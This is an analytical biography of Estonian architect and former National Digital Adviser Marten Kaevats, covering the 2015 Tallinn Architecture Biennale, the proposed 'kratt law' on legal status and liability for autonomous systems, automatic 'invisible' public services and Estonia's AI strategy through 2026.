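# Marten Kaevats: from architecture and urban planning to Estonia's National Digital Adviser

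## Architecture, neighbourhood activism and the self-driven city, 2007–2015

Marten Kaevats is an Estonian architect and city planner who became National Digital Adviser in the Government Office (Riigikantselei), the body that supports Estonia's government and prime minister. In that post he was one of the public voices of the country's early policy on artificial intelligence. He argued that algorithms should have a legal status and that the state should deliver people's entitlements without making them apply.

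In 2007 Kaevats helped to found a neighbourhood society in Tallinn, the capital, and in 2008 a web platform for local communities. In 2015 he headed the team that curated the Tallinn Architecture Biennale, which took self-driving cars as its theme. He was already involved with the government by then. *Self-driven city*, a review of the biennale by the critic Lucy Bullivant, describes him as "councillor of digital technologies" for the government's talent management programme. He completed that programme in 2017, according to *Mr. Marten Kaevats*, a biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. By the start of 2019 he was National Digital Adviser, and by 2023 he had left the post. *Marten Kaevats*, his 2023 speaker's page for the e-Governance Conference, lists him as a former adviser, an independent consultant and a co-founder of GovStack, an international initiative that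 builds reusable components for government software.

Whitehouse (2019) reports in *Enabling e-government* that, three and a half years before their interview, Kaevats could not have imagined working in the civil service. But in GovInsider's *Estonia's vision for an 'invisible government'*, he said that architecture and city planning is "thinking about complexity and complex systems", and that this was how he ended up in digital policy.

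In his later work, Kaevats took for granted the digital systems that Estonians use every day. Nearly everyone in the country of 1.3 million has a digital identity, which they can use to sign contracts, order prescriptions, file taxes and vote. Each institution keeps its own records rather than storing them in a central database, and X-Road, a set of security and communications protocols, carries data safely between institutions. When Kaevats spoke to GovInsider, X-Road connected 651 public and private institutions. Under the once-only principle, which builds on this system, a public body may not ask people for data that the state already holds. An office that needs someone's address must get it from the register that has it, if necessary with the person's permission. Kaevats told Whitehouse that the whole arrangement saves Estonia around 2% of GDP in administrative costs. He also thought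 it safer than a central system, since a hacker would have to break into 300 servers within a split second to compromise it.

In Estonian folklore, a *kratt* is a servant that its master builds from hay or household objects and sets to work. The Estonian government adopted the word as a term for an AI application, and the proposed law on responsibility for what autonomous systems do became known as the "kratt law".

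### The New World Society and Community Tools

Uus Maailm ("New World") is a district of old wooden workers' housing just south of central Tallinn. In the 2000s, younger and better-educated newcomers were moving in. Kaevats was a founding member of its neighbourhood society, the Uue Maailma Selts. *Uue Maailma Selts MTÜ*, an entry in Krediidiraportid's company database, gives the society's registration date as 12 January 2007.

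The society wanted a cleaner district with fewer cars. Its best-known activity is a street festival, which began in the same year. According to ERR News' *Annual Tallinn street festival to take place this weekend*, a notice for the twelfth edition, most streets in the festival area close to traffic, residents open pop-up cafés on their own properties, and the festival's purpose is the "somewhat un-Estonian aim" of getting to know the neighbours.

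The director Jaan Tootsen followed the group for a documentary, *The New World* (2011). CinemAmbiente, an environmental film festival that showed it, presents the founders as young people who grew up after the Soviet occupation and believed that a better world was worth fighting for. The ringleader in the film is a prankster called Erko, whose campaigns caused trouble for the police. According to the synopsis in Eesti Elu's *Uus Maailm / The New World*, the people who had once made the activists write statements explaining themselves later began to praise them, and money arrived. Tootsen asks what remains of the madness once somebody has to package it as a project. The synopsis does not mention Kaevats, which is a reason to treat the society as a group effort that he helped found.

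His biographies give it much more importance. According to the ITU biography, the society "triggered reformatory changes in participatory democracy and a revolution in civil society", and PINC's conference speaker page, *Marten Kaevats*, has the same claim in almost the same words. The similar wording suggests a common text, so the two pages hardly count as independent evidence.

Independent research gives the claim only partial support. Holvandus and Leetmaa (2016), in *The Views of Neighbourhood Associations on Collaborative Urban Governance in Tallinn, Estonia*, counted twenty-two neighbourhood associations in the city in May 2014 and interviewed representatives of fourteen. Uus Maailm, which they date to 2006, was early in the wave but not first. The Pelgulinn association dates from 1992, Nõmme's Way from 1999 and the Pirita association from 2005. They attribute the wave to the property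 boom of the mid-2000s, when almost all land in the city was privately owned and developers could largely shape the plans, and not to any single group. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Urban activism in the co-creation of public space* also describes a broad movement, but places the turn a little later, in the downturn of 2008–2011, when residents joined discussions that had previously been between landowners and officials.

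It is less clear how much democracy the associations brought. Holvandus and Leetmaa found no associations in the Soviet-era panel-housing estates, where about two thirds of Tallinn's people live. The associations spoke mainly for ethnic Estonians, in a city where slightly less than half the population is Russian-speaking, and in gentrifying districts such as Uus Maailm they spoke mostly for the newcomers. The Uus Maailm representative argued that the society could speak for the area because its work was public and open to anyone, including people who disagreed. That is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but it does less for residents who lack the time or confidence to turn up. The associations, for their part, felt that officials regarded them as a nuisance, and the researchers concluded that collaboration in Tallinn was still experimental. The New World Society was an early and conspicuous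 part of a real change, but the biographical claim that it "triggered" a "revolution" is too strong.

Community Tools, the web platform, is less well documented. According to the ITU biography, which dates it to 2008, Kaevats founded the platform and contributed to it, while PINC calls him a co-founder. Both describe it as freeware, meaning that it is free to use. Bullivant calls it open source, which would also mean that anyone may read and change the code. A firm of the same name, Community Tools Ltd, later joined the Estonian Urban Lab and eight neighbourhood associations in a project to improve dealings between residents and the city before the local elections of October 2013. EEA Grants, which funded the project, reports that eleven associations took an active part and that trust between them and the city government grew. The main product was a Good Collaboration Pact, a legal document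 to guide work between city departments and non-profit organisations, but the City Council had not ratified it when the project ended.

The Estonian Human Development Report chapter warns against optimism about new participation technology, because it is often unclear how anyone will use the opinions and data collected, or what will change as a result. Any such platform can gather residents' views cheaply, but the city still decides whether to act on them.

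### The 2015 biennale

The third Tallinn Architecture Biennale opened on 9 September 2015 under the title "Self-Driven City". The Estonian Centre of Architecture organised it, and Kaevats curated it with Alvin Järving and Kristiina Sipelgas, according to Estonian Art. Their subject was the "third industrial revolution", meaning the digitisation of manufacturing and its possible consequences. The driverless car was its most familiar symbol.

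Kaevats gave "self-driven" two meanings in *Tallinn Tests Out the Idea of Self-Driven Cars* (2015), an interview with the magazine Arterritory. It can describe a car without a driver, or anything that people or organisations take on without outright reward, sustained by a particular group or by general enthusiasm. A neighbourhood society that closes its streets for a festival is self-driven in the second sense, and the double meaning let him use one term for both eight years of activism and a new technology.

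The exhibitions leaned towards the second meaning at least as much as the first. The research group SPIN Unit curated TAB-Lab at the Kultuurikatel, a former industrial building by the harbour. One installation let visitors design a simple house on a screen, place it in a neighbourhood and 3D-print it. Another, by the media theorist Lev Manovich, used Instagram pictures from Kyiv in February 2014 to show ordinary life continuing during a revolution. Sille Pihlak and Siim Tuksam curated the main exhibition, "Body Building", at the Museum of Estonian Architecture. It brought together ten studios working with robotic fabrication and new materials. One of them, Kokkugia, generates forms with algorithms modelled on swarming insects, so the designer sets the rules of interaction and lets the shape emerge. Bullivant liked much of this but found the biennale uneven, and thought TAB-Lab needed to explain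 its messages more clearly.

The competition "Epicentre of Tallinn" introduced the theme of self-driving cars. Its site was the Viru junction, the busiest in the city, between the old town and the nineteenth-century Rotermann quarter. Architects had tried to turn the junction into a square under the first Estonian republic, in the Soviet period and again since Estonia regained independence. According to Archinfo's *Tallinn Architecture Biennale*, entrants had to design for a future in which only self-driving cars would use the streets. The jurors were Winy Maas of the Dutch practice MVRDV, Tallinn's city architect Endrik Mänd and the architect Villem Tomiste.

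They chose "Enhanced Urban Movement" by Clement Lobbens and Frederique Barchelard from twenty-three entries. Euronews' *Tallinn Architecture Biennale revisits city of the future* describes the pair as coming from Denmark and France. An Estonian team, Anni Müüripeal, Sander Paling and Märten Peterson, came second. The winning plan devoted much of the junction to greenery and amenities while still accommodating every form of transport, and even included bicycle holders. Bullivant admired the plan but doubted that anyone would build it.

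### The argument for driverless streets

The exhibitions drew on claims about how driverless cars would change a city. These claims depend on one another, and Kaevats set out most of them in the Arterritory interview.

Kaevats said that a complete changeover to driverless cars would reduce the number of cars on the roads of an average-sized European city to a tenth. Private cars stand idle for most of the day, so one vehicle available on demand could replace several of them. Congestion would disappear, along with most of the need for parking. He described the result to Euronews as a design problem, because there would be too much space and architects and landscape architects would have to decide what to do with it. He wanted to start immediately with what he called acupuncture, turning a single street or small neighbourhood into a pleasant place and giving landscape architects the job that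 traffic engineers had been doing.

Kaevats also argued that existing streets would suit driverless cars, so a city would need vehicles, servers and control systems but no fundamental rebuilding. He argued that the city would even save money, because it could stop building interchanges and overpasses that cost hundreds of millions each.

He thought the car industry would go along with this out of self-interest. If the number of cars collapsed, manufacturers could protect their income only by keeping the vehicles and selling kilometres. In ten years, he predicted, people would buy kilometres from BMW instead of a new car. He accepted that about five percent of people, drivers and those in related services, would lose their jobs. He proposed using part of the money saved on roads to retrain them, while the education system prepared fewer people for such work.

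Kaevats hoped self-driving cars would create a public space without fear. Parents teach a child starting school to look both ways before stepping into the road, and he saw this lesson as a sign of the fear that the street outside the home puts into every child. He said that a self-driving car would one day hit a child and cause a scandal, but that such accidents would be a small fraction of the number at the time.

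Modelling published the same year supported Kaevats's tenfold figure and his view that fewer cars would free up space. *Urban Mobility System Upgrade*, from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, simulated Lisbon with shared self-driving vehicles taking over all trips by car and bus. When passengers shared rides and the metro kept running, about a tenth of the cars could provide the same mobility. On-street parking became unnecessary, which freed roughly a fifth of the street surface.

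In the Lisbon simulation, the total distance driven rose by 6% even in that best case, because the cars replaced buses and had to travel to reach their next passengers. It rose by 89% when each party rode separately and there was no metro. Each remaining car was driven much further, so a tenfold cut in the number of cars would not necessarily end congestion. Whether a street becomes a place without fear also depends more on how many vehicles pass, and how they behave, than on how many the city has. Kaevats's business model makes this problem worse, because a company that sells kilometres has an incentive to sell more of them, and he named no charge or limit to restrain it.

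The tenfold figure assumes a complete changeover, but when asked in the interview whether the city would prohibit traditional cars, Kaevats said no. He predicted "a mixture of everything", with some wealthy people still owning cars and hobbyists still showing off old ones. If only a few people kept their own cars, the figure would change little. But the Lisbon modellers also tested a city in which shared vehicles carried only half of car travel, and there the total distance driven rose by between 30% and 90%. Traffic could therefore be worse during a long transition than before or after it.

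Savings on infrastructure also depend on politics. Existing roads may well suit driverless cars, but a city saves money only if it stops building new ones. Tallinn kept building, and one of its largest projects of the following years was Reidi Road, a multi-lane road along the seafront. According to the Estonian Human Development Report chapter, civic groups won an agreement in 2018 for fewer lanes, a narrower road and lower speeds, but the city government withdrew from it in the spring of 2019. This was a setback for two causes Kaevats had campaigned for, quieter streets and residents' say in them.

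The timetable has proved least accurate. Arterritory reported that Tallinn aimed to run a pilot in 2018, when Estonia was due to hold the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and to switch completely to driverless cars in 2030. It reported that Dubai had the same goal for 2020, but people there were still driving when that date passed. At the end of 2026, drivers still fill Tallinn's streets, and a complete switch by 2030 would mean replacing or banning nearly every car in the city, which Kaevats had ruled out. He acknowledged at the time that things never go exactly as hoped, and defended a "positive dream" as a useful tool for getting somewhere. When he spoke to Whitehouse in early 2019, Estonia was still working out who is legally responsible when a self-driving car causes an accident.

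## Government adviser and the proposal to give algorithms a legal status

At the 2015 biennale and later in government, Kaevats considered the question of who is responsible for a driverless car. In government, this led to a proposal to give algorithms their own legal status.

### The post in the Government Office

The exact date Kaevats took up the post is unclear. His remark to Whitehouse in January 2019 about his unexpected career implies that he started after the middle of 2015. RIA's *e-Eesti rahvusvahelise maine edendamise tegevuskava lisa 1*, an annex to a December 2016 plan for Estonia's digital reputation abroad, lists Siim Sikkut as an adviser in the Strategy Unit. By October 2017 Sikkut was in charge of the government's IT strategy, according to Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person*, and Kaevats was talking to journalists as a government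 digital officer. Kaevats may have succeeded Sikkut between those dates, or the unit may have employed both men at once.

It is also unclear when he left. The Embassy of Japan in Estonia's *Ambassador KITAOKA had a meeting with Mr. KAEVATS* (2020) places him in the Strategy Unit on 20 November 2020. The ITU biography still listed him in post in 2021, so he left between then and his 2023 biography for the e-Governance Conference.

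His formal title was Adviser of the Strategy Unit, and "National Digital Adviser" was the version for foreign audiences. He told GovInsider that he was "an in-house visionary for the Estonian government", and the ITU biography adds the unofficial title of Chief Innovation Officer. In February 2020 he went to Japan with Prime Minister Jüri Ratas's delegation. The 2023 biography describes him as having been "responsible for digital and innovation in Estonia", which overstates his role. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications ran the digital state, and by March 2018 Sikkut was its deputy secretary general for state information systems. Kaevats could raise a subject, explain it in public and help to bring ministries together, but the ministries had to write the laws.

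### From traffic rules to a law on robots

The self-driving vehicles task force started work in November 2016 on a fairly narrow problem. Under Estonian law, the person in the driver's seat was responsible for the driving even when the car had full control. Nobody in the country had yet discussed how to adapt the rules for testing and using fully self-driving vehicles.

The law firm Triniti prepared a legal analysis for the government, dated October 2017. Roland Pihlakas, who works on ways of assigning legal accountability for AI, later collected extracts from it and reworded some so that they could stand alone. *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted "kratiseaduse" raportist* (Pihlakas, 2018) shows that feedback on the project pushed the lawyers away from traffic law and towards general legislation. If parliament wrote special rules for cars, it would have to write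 more for each new kind of machine. The lawyers instead proposed a single category, the "intelligent robot", which would cover any device or technology that can work entirely without human control, choosing its actions and judging their consequences from information about its surroundings.

Kaevats argued publicly for this wider law. "Self-driving vehicles are just robots on wheels," he said in Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots* (autumn 2017), adding that existing traffic rules were not enough for them. According to the article, the planned law would also cover smart refrigerators, teddy bears, trading bots and Siri. Kaevats said that the first full draft had come out on 16 October. He probably meant the analysis, which set out four possible approaches and was still some way from being a bill.

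The Estonian parliament had just regulated one kind of robot separately. In June 2017, as Bloomberg reported, it allowed delivery robots to travel without a human assistant at up to 6 kilometres per hour, provided that the user had liability insurance and put contact details on the machine. An injured pedestrian would therefore have someone to contact and an insurer to pay for the harm, and parliament did not have to decide what a robot is. Kaevats's better argument concerned how many such laws Estonia would eventually need.

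Kaevats's role is less clear than his biographies suggest. PINC dates his work on preparing society for self-driving transport to 2015, and the e-Governance Conference calls him "the initiator of the Estonian AI policy, law and practice". He was certainly an early and persistent advocate. But a project manager at the Estonian ICT Cluster told Emerging Europe that the task force's legal team had worked out the solution, and Sikkut was seeking political support for the same law from the Economy Ministry.

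In March 2018 the Government Office and the ministry announced the AI expert group, which was to draft a national strategy and a bill. According to the Government Office of Estonia's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018), the bill would allow fully autonomous information systems "in all areas of life". The discussion, which had been about cars less than eighteen months earlier, now covered all autonomous software.

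### The four options

Estonian law distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties, from the capacity to act, the ability to make valid transactions oneself. A child has full legal capacity but only limited capacity to act. Triniti's most ambitious option drew on the rules for people with limited capacity to act.

Under this option, an owner could enter an intelligent robot in a public register, making it a robot-agent with limited legal capacity, limited capacity to act, or both. A robot-agent would be neither a thing nor a person, and the law would apply the rules for things or persons to it as needed. An unregistered robot would remain a thing, and its keeper would be liable for the danger it created, regardless of fault.

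A more cautious option treated every robot as a thing without legal capacity, roughly as the law treats animals, but allowed its owner or keeper to give consent through it. If the robot placed an order, the law would treat the order as its owner's agreement.

Triniti's remaining two options were a separate robotics act, which would define intelligent robots and set out the rights, duties and liability of their producers and keepers, and a change to the law for motor vehicles only. Neither option let robots make transactions in any form.

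For the robot-agent option, the lawyers suggested three ways to limit what a robot could agree to, such as when a delivery robot has to pay for charging. If the law treated the robot's keeper as a guardian, the register would list charging contracts among the things the robot could do alone, and the keeper would handle everything else. Under a consent rule, the robot would need the keeper's approval beforehand, and a purchase without it would be void unless the keeper approved it later. Under a "pocket money" rule, the keeper would set aside a sum, such as 50 euros, that the robot could spend on anything.

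Whichever rule applied, the register would show the limits in real time, so that the charging company could check them before selling anything. The lawyers wanted to avoid transactions whose validity was uncertain. A shop can usually see that a customer is a child, but it cannot tell by looking at a robot whether its owner has allowed it to spend 50 euros or 5,000.

The lawyers were convinced that making robots a new kind of person was neither necessary nor sensible, now or in the foreseeable future, because a robot carries out tasks set by a producer or keeper. They also declined to propose that the robot itself be liable. The law would recognise its behaviour only as something done in its keeper's interest, so the robot could not commit a civil wrong or a crime.

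### Kaevats's argument and the comparison with companies

In the March 2018 announcement, Kaevats based his case on how learning systems work. He said that their algorithms act as a black box and that even the creator is not always sure why a system made a particular decision. These systems lack the "classical cause-and-effect relations" of ordinary software. Developers can only keep improving the algorithm until it decides as well as a human or better. Somebody must still answer for the results, and he considered the question of who that should be unresolved.

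By January 2019 he had suggested to Whitehouse that algorithms could have a legal status as separate entities, so that courts could rule on their liabilities and responsibilities as they do with companies. Others were already discussing the idea. *AI and the Kratt momentum*, a 2018 article from Invest in Estonia, the state's investment agency, calls a status similar to that of companies the biggest conversation starter in the debate.

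The comparison goes much further than the analysis did, and further than Kaevats himself had gone in 2017. That year he told Emerging Europe that the government wanted to give every AI "representative rights", which would let it buy and sell on its owner's behalf. This is very close to the robot-agent, which would act for a human or company that held the rights and duties. A company, by contrast, holds rights and duties itself, and humans act for it.

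The black-box premises are sound enough, but they do not justify creating a separate legal entity. Being unable to reconstruct a machine's decision matters a great deal when a court must determine who was careless, but much less when the law imposes liability regardless of carelessness. Estonia already imposes such liability on the keeper of a motor vehicle, who bears the risk of using a dangerous thing for his or her own purposes. The lawyers thought this risk included failures of automation. Some Estonian legal writers wanted to exempt autonomous vehicles, arguing that people will not buy a car if they are liable for crashes they could not prevent. The lawyers disagreed and pointed to compulsory insurance as the remedy.

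A further difficulty is that an algorithm, unlike a company, has no assets with which to pay damages unless somebody gives it a fund or buys insurance for it. The money then comes from the owner, the producer or an insurer, and the law can make any of them pay without creating a legal entity in between.

The comparison is most attractive where many parties share responsibility. A rental firm may own the car, a producer may have built it, many contributors may have written its open-source code, and the system may have gone on learning after they had all finished their work. An entity with its own money would spare the victim from having to work out who was responsible. But a compensation fund would do the same, and the lawyers noted proposals for one, including a state insurance fund that would replace civil liability for self-driving crashes altogether.

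### A bus and a Škoda

A Škoda Octavia and a self-driving bus collided at the junction of Lennujaama and Sepise streets in Tallinn on 14 July, most probably in 2020. The bne IntelliNews report gives no year, but it describes the kratt law as still in preparation and the rules as a matter for the Ministry of Justice. The ministry received that task under the national AI action plan of July 2019, and the government was abandoning the law by 2021. Kalda, Sell and Soe (2021) also count two self-driving services in the city in 2020 in *Use case of Autonomous Vehicle shuttle and passenger acceptance analysis*.

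The Škoda had reportedly pulled out in front of the bus, which had the right of way. The Škoda's driver called the police because nobody, including the bus's operator, knew how to record the accident. The bus firm's insurer considered it irrelevant whether a roadworthy vehicle had a driver. It would pay as usual if it was clear which vehicle had caused the collision and the parties agreed.

If the bus had been a registered robot-agent, the register would have listed what it was allowed to buy or sign, which would not have helped here because a crash is not a transaction. The bus could not have been liable, so any claim would have been against the Škoda's side or, if the bus had been in the wrong, against the firm that ran it. The result would have been the same if the bus had been an object that could convey its owner's consent, because nobody had consented to anything.

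A robotics act could have helped more, by specifying what data the firm had to keep and who should receive it after an accident. The lawyers had discussed putting a recorder in each car and had asked who would own the recordings and when producers would have to hand them over.

Changing only motor vehicle law would have come closest to addressing the actual problem, which was that nobody knew who should fill in the form. Turk (2019), in *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus*, presented wording that defines an "operator" as the person or intelligent robot that starts the autonomous technology. On the bus, that would presumably have been the safety operator the Economy Ministry required on board. But if the bus had started itself, it would have been its own operator, and the law would still have needed to name a human or a company to deal with the police.

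The insurer was therefore right about this collision, but the case was easy, since a human was apparently at fault. If the bus had instead hit a pedestrian because it had wrongly learned that it had priority, the firm and its insurer would still have had to compensate the pedestrian. Recovering the money from the producer would be harder, because the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Kaevats's black box makes this difficult to prove. Giving the bus a legal status would not remove that obstacle, though a rule requiring the producer to prove that the product was sound might.

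Estonian law still prohibits fully autonomous vehicles and regards the remote operator of a vehicle as its driver, with full responsibility. When a remotely operated taxi crashed in Tallinn on 23 July 2026, legal experts thought existing traffic law was flexible enough to cover it, though wider use could expose gaps, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026).

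### How the kratt law ended

Lawyers objected to the kratt law from the beginning. Triniti warned that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law", Bloomberg reported. This objection applies more to the comparison with companies than to the robot-agent, which Triniti had designed to avoid personhood. Sikkut, however, saw advantages in giving AI the same legal status as people and companies.

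Tallinn University of Technology raised a more practical objection in 2019, in a study commissioned by the government. According to Nyman-Metcalf in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, the university advised against a single AI law because the issues had too little in common and much of the technology was not developed enough to regulate meaningfully. This advice was consistent with how Estonia had built its digital state, by fitting technology into ordinary laws and avoiding special statutes for each tool.

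In 2017 the bill was due in parliament by March 2019, and by 2018 the deadline had moved to June 2019. The Ministry of Justice published a proposal on 14 August 2020, but it was for a rather different law.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020) is about how algorithms can affect people's fundamental rights. Its examples come from abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and in Houston, a school authority used an algorithm to dismiss teachers and could not explain in court how it worked. The ministry had no evidence of widespread violations in Estonia and presented the proposed law as a precaution. It planned to cover simple, fixed algorithms as well as learning ones, because either kind can result in unlawful treatment.

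The strictest duties would apply to high-risk systems, such as those that profile people for a public authority or make decisions with legal consequences. Anyone using such a system would have to assess its effects on rights beforehand, explain the logic behind its decisions and keep it under human supervision. Supervision meant that somebody had to check the system at regular intervals, not that an official had to review every decision.

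The ministry also wanted to let public bodies issue fully automatic decisions only where a specific law allowed it and an official would have had no discretion. Pilving and Mikiver (2020) had examined the same problem in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*. They pointed out that much of the law consists of deliberately open terms such as "overriding public interest", which an official must interpret and a programmer cannot simply turn into variables. Monika Mikiver was also the ministry's contact for the proposal.

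The proposal left civil liability, the question that had started the effort, for separate analysis, and the ministry expected the European Union to address it. The proposal also dropped the idea of the robot-agent. Kaevats had asked how the law should treat an algorithm that causes harm, but the ministry was now considering how to protect people from the bodies that use algorithms.

The ministry planned to consult on a bill for this narrower law in the first half of 2021 and have it in force in 2022. But when the European Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation in 2021, Nyman-Metcalf writes, the government abandoned a general national law and worked on the European one instead. This was sensible for a country of Estonia's size. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so Estonia would have had to rewrite its own law almost as soon as it had passed it. The ministry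 had also warned that Estonian requirements that differed from other countries' could split the single market and make Estonian firms less competitive.

### Identity codes for AI agents

In June 2026 Estonia returned to the problem of software that acts for people. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announces that Prime Minister Kristen Michal has backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" from Eesti.ai, an advisory board set up on his initiative. An AI agent with such a code could act for a person, company or other organisation within set limits, and others could verify and audit its actions.

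The user would set those limits. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026) gives examples of agents allowed only to view information, to draft documents or prepare payments, or to act up to a certain sum. At present, someone who wants an AI assistant to file a declaration may have to give it access to the whole account. With a separate identity, the agent could have access for one task only and leave its own record of what it did.

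The spending limit closely resembles the pocket money rule of 2017, and a code that others can check would serve some of the purposes of the robot-agent register. However, an identifier does not give an agent legal capacity. An AI ID code could show that a certain agent prepared a payment for a certain company and was allowed to spend up to 500 euros, but it would not make the agent the owner of the money or a party to the contract. That would require parliament to change the law on who can hold rights and duties, which the announced plan does not include.

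A code also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent spends 5,000 euros despite a 500-euro limit, the audit trail will show this, but the law must still divide the loss among the user, the developer and the seller who accepted the order. Michal said that it must be clear who is ultimately responsible. When the government announced the plan, DigiconAsia (2026) listed liability, enforcement and the timetable among the unresolved issues.

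## Automatic public services and Estonia's AI strategy

While lawyers and ministries argued over the kratt law, Kaevats was promoting another idea abroad, "invisible government". He told GovInsider that "the best service is something that you even didn't notice you got". In January 2019 he told Whitehouse that people entitled to something from the state should receive it automatically, without having to find the right office or apply.

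### What makes a service invisible

An online form does not meet this definition, however well it works. When Kaevats spoke to the journalist Mark Say for *Estonia's new dreams for e-government*, 99% of Estonia's state services were already online, but a parent using a website still had to know about a benefit and claim it.

Online forms can also be stricter than paper ones. In slides for a talk in Kyiv, the Supreme Court judge Ivo Pilving describes a weapons permit case in which a police portal would not accept an application from someone called Tammer without a psychiatrist's certificate. Tammer could not get the certificate in time because of long waiting lists. The Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for the missing parts. The court therefore excused Tammer's lateness, though the majority did not consider the portal's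 design unlawful.

Automating the decision is not enough to make a public service invisible, because the state must also start the process. For small claims of up to 8,000 euros, Estonian courts use a procedure in which a computer issues orders from information that the parties supply (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026), but the claimant still has to start the case.

Such a service does not necessarily need AI. Pilving and Mikiver give the example of Estonian land-tax statements, which a computer produces entirely from set rules. A learning system instead fits its calculation to past data. The simplest kind, a linear regression, calculates an output ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are known facts and the w's are weights. To predict the price of a flat, the facts might be its floor area, number of rooms and distance from the centre. The program adjusts the weights itself until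 its predictions deviate as little as possible from past sale prices.

The state can pay many benefits automatically without AI. In June 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, raised the single parent's child allowance from 80 to 100 euros a month, effective 1 September. A program that pays it needs only a list of eligible parents and the new amount.

Much of the AI that Kaevats praised has little to do with invisible government, in which people receive benefits without applying for them. He told Say about software that checks satellite images to see whether farmers who receive EU support have mown their fields. It cost 100,000 euros to develop and saved an estimated 750,000 euros in inspectors' time in its first year. He also mentioned a system that matches unemployed people with jobs. He said the share who stayed in their new job for at least six months had risen from 45% to 74%, although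 a better job market may explain some or all of the rise.

### The example of a birth

Kaevats usually explained the idea using the example of a child's birth. He told Whitehouse that the parents would receive an email within minutes, setting out their benefits and offering a choice of kindergartens. He told Say that both parents would get a congratulatory message with details of how much the state and the municipality would pay them and when.

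In those few minutes, the hospital's record of the birth would have to reach the population register, which would link the child to its parents. GovInsider reported that Estonia already registered babies automatically. The benefits agency's program would then apply its rules to facts such as the date of birth and the number of older siblings. The municipality would look up the family's address, work out any payment of its own and check which kindergartens had places. X-Road could carry the queries between these offices, and under the once-only principle the parents would not have to answer them.

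The parents would still have to name the child, and Kaevats told Say that they could change the name. Someone would also have to decide whose bank account should receive the money.

Kaevats told Whitehouse that parents would choose a kindergarten, but his message to parents in the GovInsider interview was "Don't worry about kindergarten, everything has been taken care of." The first version is more realistic because a register can show which kindergarten is nearest to the family's home, but not that a grandmother across town will be collecting the child. Emailing parents a list of kindergartens therefore amounts to sending them an application that the state has completed as far as it can.

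### Data, discretion and consent

The birth service works only if the state's data are complete and correct. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), the government's AI expert group, found that officials had no central place to see what data each institution held. Medical records written as free text had delayed health projects. Data quality was a particular problem in projects that needed data from other institutions, as a birth service would.

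Applications also give people a chance to correct the state's information. Suppose the population register lists a family in the wrong municipality. If the parents apply to the right one, they will either get the money or receive a refusal they can challenge. Without an application, the right municipality sends nothing, and the parents may not notice. The state could reduce this risk by telling people which facts it checked and what it concluded, even when they are due nothing, but these notices would make the service more visible.

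The expert group proposed that the law treat the actions of a public body's AI as those of the body itself. Under this rule, the state could not escape liability for the AI's mistakes by blaming the software's creator or an error in the data.

Kaevats's idea also assumes that a computer can work out what people are entitled to. It can for a flat allowance, but not for all public help. At the sitting where parliament raised the single parent's allowance, it also amended the Child Protection Act so that help for children would depend on their actual needs. Someone has to assess those needs, and two competent child protection workers may disagree about them.

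Machine learning does not solve this problem. Pilving and Mikiver point out that it finds statistical correlations, which are neither causes nor legal grounds. They compare rash use of it to "exercising governmental authority in line with a horoscope". Their objection is strongest where an authority must give reasons for its decision. An authority that applies a fixed rule can cite the rule and the facts, and the person can dispute either. A family has much less to dispute when the decision rests only on a model's estimate that it probably does not need help.

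In 2019 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, authorised automatic decisions in a few fields, including tax and unemployment insurance, and the government planned to present a general bill by June 2020. One later bill lapsed when parliament's term ended. The Riigikogu passed an act on automated administrative procedure in June 2026, by 46 votes to 7 with two abstentions. The act provides for clear notice of how a procedure works, so that people know why the state has made a decision and how they can challenge it. *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, an opinion by university critics, had objected that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the bill's effects on fundamental rights.

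Kaevats assumed that people would rather not apply. This is hard to dispute for a child benefit, but some people may not want one office to learn from another that they have lost a job or a spouse. His answer, he told Say, was that people would be able to specify who could see each kind of information about them and withdraw that permission at any time. They could also volunteer facts, such as being vegan, so that anyone providing meals on a journey would know.

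This control conflicts with automatic service because the state cannot automatically pay an income-tested benefit to someone who has withheld their income data. Kaevats's claim that every citizen is "the owner of their own information" was also too strong. As the expert group explained, data protection law often lets the state process personal data without consent if it has another legal basis, although it may not reuse the data for a purpose that contradicts the original one.

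He also argued that people trust the system because they can see who has looked at their data and why. But he told Say that "not many people check it as they trust the system". If so, the trust came first for most people. The access log may still deter officials from snooping, since they might be caught. It is less useful against a wrong decision, because a list of who opened a file does not show how a program reached its result.

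### The AI expert group

The AI expert group announced in March 2018 had until April 2019 to draft a bill and a strategy and to explain AI to the public. The Government Office of Estonia said it would coordinate the group in cooperation with the Economy Ministry. By the time the group reported in May 2019, the ministry was leading it with the Government Office. The consultancy EY supported the work and prepared the report.

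The group had seventeen full members. Siim Sikkut of the Economy Ministry chaired it, with Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, as his alternate. Two more of the ministry's deputy secretaries general had seats, as did officials from the justice and education ministries, the Information System Authority (RIA), Statistics Estonia and the business agency Enterprise Estonia. Kaevats was the only member from the Government Office. The remaining members came from three universities, the IT industry association, EY and two technology companies, Veriff and MindTitan.

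The group found that public bodies had introduced or begun testing 16 AI applications, up from a few a year earlier. None made decisions independently. Estonia's existing digital agenda set a target of 50, which the group estimated would require an initial investment of 7–8 million euros by the end of 2020. It also wanted the number of institutions using AI to rise from 10 to 25.

Much of the report is about why officials were not already using AI. Many did not know what it could do for them, and some feared having to repay EU money if a project failed. One institution delayed a project because its staff could not agree on the difference between a kratt and machine learning.

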